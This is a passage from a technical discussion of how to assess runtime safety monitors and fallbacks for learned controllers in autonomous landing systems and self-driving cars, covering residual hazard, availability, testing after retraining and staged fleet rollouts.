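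| Image and internal state | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the operating-conditions and image monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 but lowered availability by 0.275. The operating-conditions and internal-state monitors achieved the same hazard reduction while lowering availability by only 0.203. With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell to 0.105, but the monitors rejected correct runway detections in 31.1% of all images.

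Much of this reduction comes from rejecting many images. The operating-conditions and image monitors together rejected 34.9% of images. Rejecting the same share at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 0.131, almost as low as the observed 0.127. Only the internal-state monitor was clearly better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Residual hazard alone can therefore make a poor monitor look effective, so developers should compare it with the residual hazard from random rejection at the same rate.

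The image monitor was much more useful on damaged images. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness to the test set. Mild noise raised the network's error rate to 31.9%. The image monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8% of the images. The internal-state monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. The best combination therefore depends on how often the aircraft will meet such conditions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of all these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

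None of these figures is an accident probability, because the study treats each image separately and includes no fallback. An aircraft that rejects one image may be able to use the next. If it rejects every image, it has to abandon the landing or hand control to a pilot, and the effect on safety depends on how well the abandoned landing or handover goes.

### Evidence for the whole system

Developers should test the controller, monitor and fallback together, in the versions that will run on the road. For each demand, they need to know whether the controller alone would have caused an accident, whether and when the monitor intervened, and what happened after the fallback took over. The paired runs that Terrosi and colleagues used show whether the controller alone would have caused an accident. A full test also needs runs in which the monitor may intervene at any time, because otherwise it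 would miss accidents caused by the monitor's false alarms.

Developers can better identify what to repair if they record the fallback's outcome separately. If the monitor detects hazards in time but the car still crashes, the fallback needs improvement, and lowering the alarm threshold will mostly add false alarms. If the car crashes without the monitor raising an alarm, a stronger fallback would not have helped.

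More testing is needed as the controller improves. A controller that creates hazards on 0.04% of demands needs about 250,000 simulated demands to produce 100 hazards. If the monitor misses 50 of them, its true miss rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Testing the whole system directly would take about 30,000 independent demands without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the accident probability per demand is below 0.01%.

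Retraining the controller makes these results out of date. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the whole combination after every change to a learned component, and acknowledge that this is far more work than assessing the parts separately. Developers can save some effort by replaying recorded hazards from earlier versions to check whether a new monitor has become worse at detecting them. But these recordings cannot contain the new kinds of failure that a retrained controller may introduce.

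In their safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) expect developers to repeat earlier tests after retraining to show that the component performs as well as before. Such tests are necessary, but if they cover only the controller, a change that makes the vehicle less safe can still pass. C5 would have passed them easily. The templates also require an assessment of how the change affects the rest of the system, including whether the monitor needs additional protections.

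Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing an update to part of a fleet first. Several versions may then be on the road at once, so developers should record which controller and monitor were running in each incident and keep separate figures for each pairing. Road data takes a long time to become informative. In one of their examples, an autonomous car gave up control 110 times in 1.4 million miles, and this record supports the claim that it would have at most 89 crashes per million miles. Conventional vehicles in the United States have about two.

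Aviation guidelines, as Littlewood and Rushby described them in 2012, suggest that a function needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, can combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. This lets designers use a more complex controller, but only if the monitor meets the strictest requirements. Designers would find it hard to justify the same arrangement with a learned monitor that has a known miss rate.
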